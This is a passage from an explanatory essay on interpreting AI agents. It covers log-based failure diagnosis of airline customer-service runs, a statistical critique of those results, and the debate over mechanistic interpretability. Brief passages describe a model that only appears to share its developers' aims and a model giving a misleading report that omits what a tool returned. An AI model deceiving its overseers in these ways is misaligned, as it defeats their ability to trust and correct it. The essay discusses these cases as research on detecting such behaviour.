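The agent experiment used logs from 50 airline customer-service tasks, in which the model o4-mini had to do things such as rebook a flight. GPT-5 read each log and checked for six kinds of problem, without being told whether the run had succeeded. The clearest sign of failure was losing track of the current state, for instance by relying on a restriction that no longer applied. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

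These figures don't match the paper's table of results, which gives 28 successes. They fit 6 successes in 16 runs with the problem and 25 in 34 runs without it, a total of 31. The difference in success rates was also the largest of six and came from only 50 runs, so luck may have exaggerated it. A problem in a failed run's log also may not have caused the failure. GPT-5 found incorrect tool calls in 45% of successful runs and only 32% of failed ones, perhaps because agents that attempt more complicated calls make more mistakes that they can recover from.

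On a second set of tasks, which required web searches, only 2 of 33 runs succeeded. Chaduvula and colleagues call poor tool choice decisive here because it appeared in about half of the failures and in neither success. But even if poor tool choice had no effect on success, it would be absent from both successes by chance nearly 30% of the time.

To compare the two approaches, they trained a small model to predict success on the airline tasks from GPT-5's six verdicts, then applied a feature-attribution method to that model. The method ranked losing track of the state second, behind straying from the user's goal, but couldn't show where any particular run had gone wrong.

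That result was almost guaranteed, because six verdicts on a whole run contain no information about individual steps. The experiment shows how much information a summary loses, but it doesn't test feature attribution on the agent itself. The researchers also didn't check GPT-5's diagnoses by correcting the steps it identified and rerunning the agent, so a diagnosis from a log is still an informed guess about the cause.

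### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Researchers disagree about how much effort mechanistic accounts deserve. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue for studying high-level properties instead. They compare neural networks to the weather, a complex system that meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. They also doubt that a model terabytes in size can be explained briefly enough for a person to hold the explanation in mind, because a much smaller model could then presumably do the same job. Any short explanation will leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

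Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with the field's record up to 2025. For example, researchers spent months looking for the components behind a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They found some, but these worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather detect and control what a model does by using *representations*, which are patterns of activity across many neurons.

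The web-agent study gives them some support. Steering along a direction in the activations, the kind of method they favour, fixed 85% of the errors, while interventions on components fixed at most 8.9%. But the direction also worked less well when the format changed, so using a direction instead of components didn't remove the problem they describe in Chinchilla.

Their argument about unusual cases also applies to high-level descriptions, which leave out at least as much. The attribution graph for 491 also shows that one decision can be explained without compressing the whole model. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a further reason to look inside. They argue that safety measures based on behaviour aren't robust against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. They add that it isn't clear whether current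 mechanistic methods can deal with such a model either. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept most of this, since representations are internal too. The remaining dispute is whether tracing the steps between representations is worth the effort.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that it is, because they believe the network already contains an explanation that researchers can extract. A network that copes with new inputs must have learned some of the structure in its training data, and in their view the computation that uses this structure is itself an explanation of what the network does. They therefore want an explanation to match the model step by step, and not only in its outputs. Claude's story about carrying the 1 gives the right output but the wrong steps. If $s_i$ is what the explanation predicts at layer $i$ and $x_i$ is the network's actual activation, the explanation is faithful to the extent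 that $s_i$ and $x_i$ match at every layer for the inputs in question.

The word "match" is the weak point because comparing a step in an explanation with a list of numbers requires a way to translate between them, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right degree of precision, and even the right way to measure it, depend on what the explanation is for.

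They make two other concessions that matter for agents. Mechanistic explanations, as they define them, cover a neural network and not the software around it, and in their words "only systems behave". If an agent fails because that software dropped a message, studying the network's layers will not reveal the cause. They also rely on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in how such a network works, which they call *explanatory optimism*. They offer no argument that it is true, and say that the field would face insurmountable obstacles if it were false.

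Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers take a more pragmatic position. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, they announced in March 2025 that they would give sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. On one task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline. The team has since put more weight on specific safety problems. It chooses a *proxy task*, a measurable stand-in for the real problem, and judges a method by its performance on that task, whether or not the method reveals a mechanism. Barez and colleagues treat this approach as one of six orientations in the field and contrast it with "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding.

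The pragmatic approach makes it harder to mistake an attractive diagram for progress. But a proxy task can only cover problems that somebody has thought of, and a method can do well on it for reasons that nobody understands. On the original prompts, the web agent's steering direction would have looked like a success, and nobody could tell from its score that a numbered list would remove about a third of its effect. DeepMind's researchers would presumably add numbered lists to the test, but that wouldn't cover the next unexpected change.

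### Questions and costs

Much of the dispute is easier to settle for a particular question than for the whole field:

| Account | A question it can answer | What the answer costs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy graph or decision tree | What does the agent usually do in this kind of situation? | Recorded behaviour, well-chosen predicates for a graph, and sometimes an agent that one can query |
| Self-explanation | What might the agent do in a similar case? | One more reply, plus experiments to find out whether it is true |
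| Diagnosis from a log | At which step did this run probably go wrong? | A complete log and a careful reader, plus new runs to confirm the cause |
| Probe | Is a known kind of error likely now? | Access to activations and labelled examples, and fresh tests when the prompt changes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which concepts are active that nobody asked about? | Training on many activations, then naming and checking the features |
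| Attribution graph | How did the model arrive at this output? | Readable features, an expert's time for each prompt, and tests on the original network |

These studies needed greatly different resources. The 50 airline runs cost about $11, and Chaduvula and colleagues analysed them without specialised hardware. Aghzal and colleagues ran all their experiments on one high-end processor. The search for a single mechanism in Chinchilla took months.

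An account that takes more work to produce isn't always better, even for a serious problem. Suppose a neural network controlled the engineer robot. A site manager who wanted to know when it would reach the western rooms could use a decision tree, while an attribution graph of one move would be little help. If the manager had to be certain that the robot never cleared rubble during a search, neither would be enough. A rule in the surrounding software that blocked the action would take less work and be more reliable.

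Software can enforce such a rule only if someone can specify what to block. That is easy for clearing rubble or using page elements that aren't on a list. It is much harder for a misleading report, such as an answer of 491 that leaves out what the tool returned, because whether the model is deceiving anyone depends partly on why it gave that answer. An attribution graph can be worth an expert's time for such questions, even if it answers them only in part.
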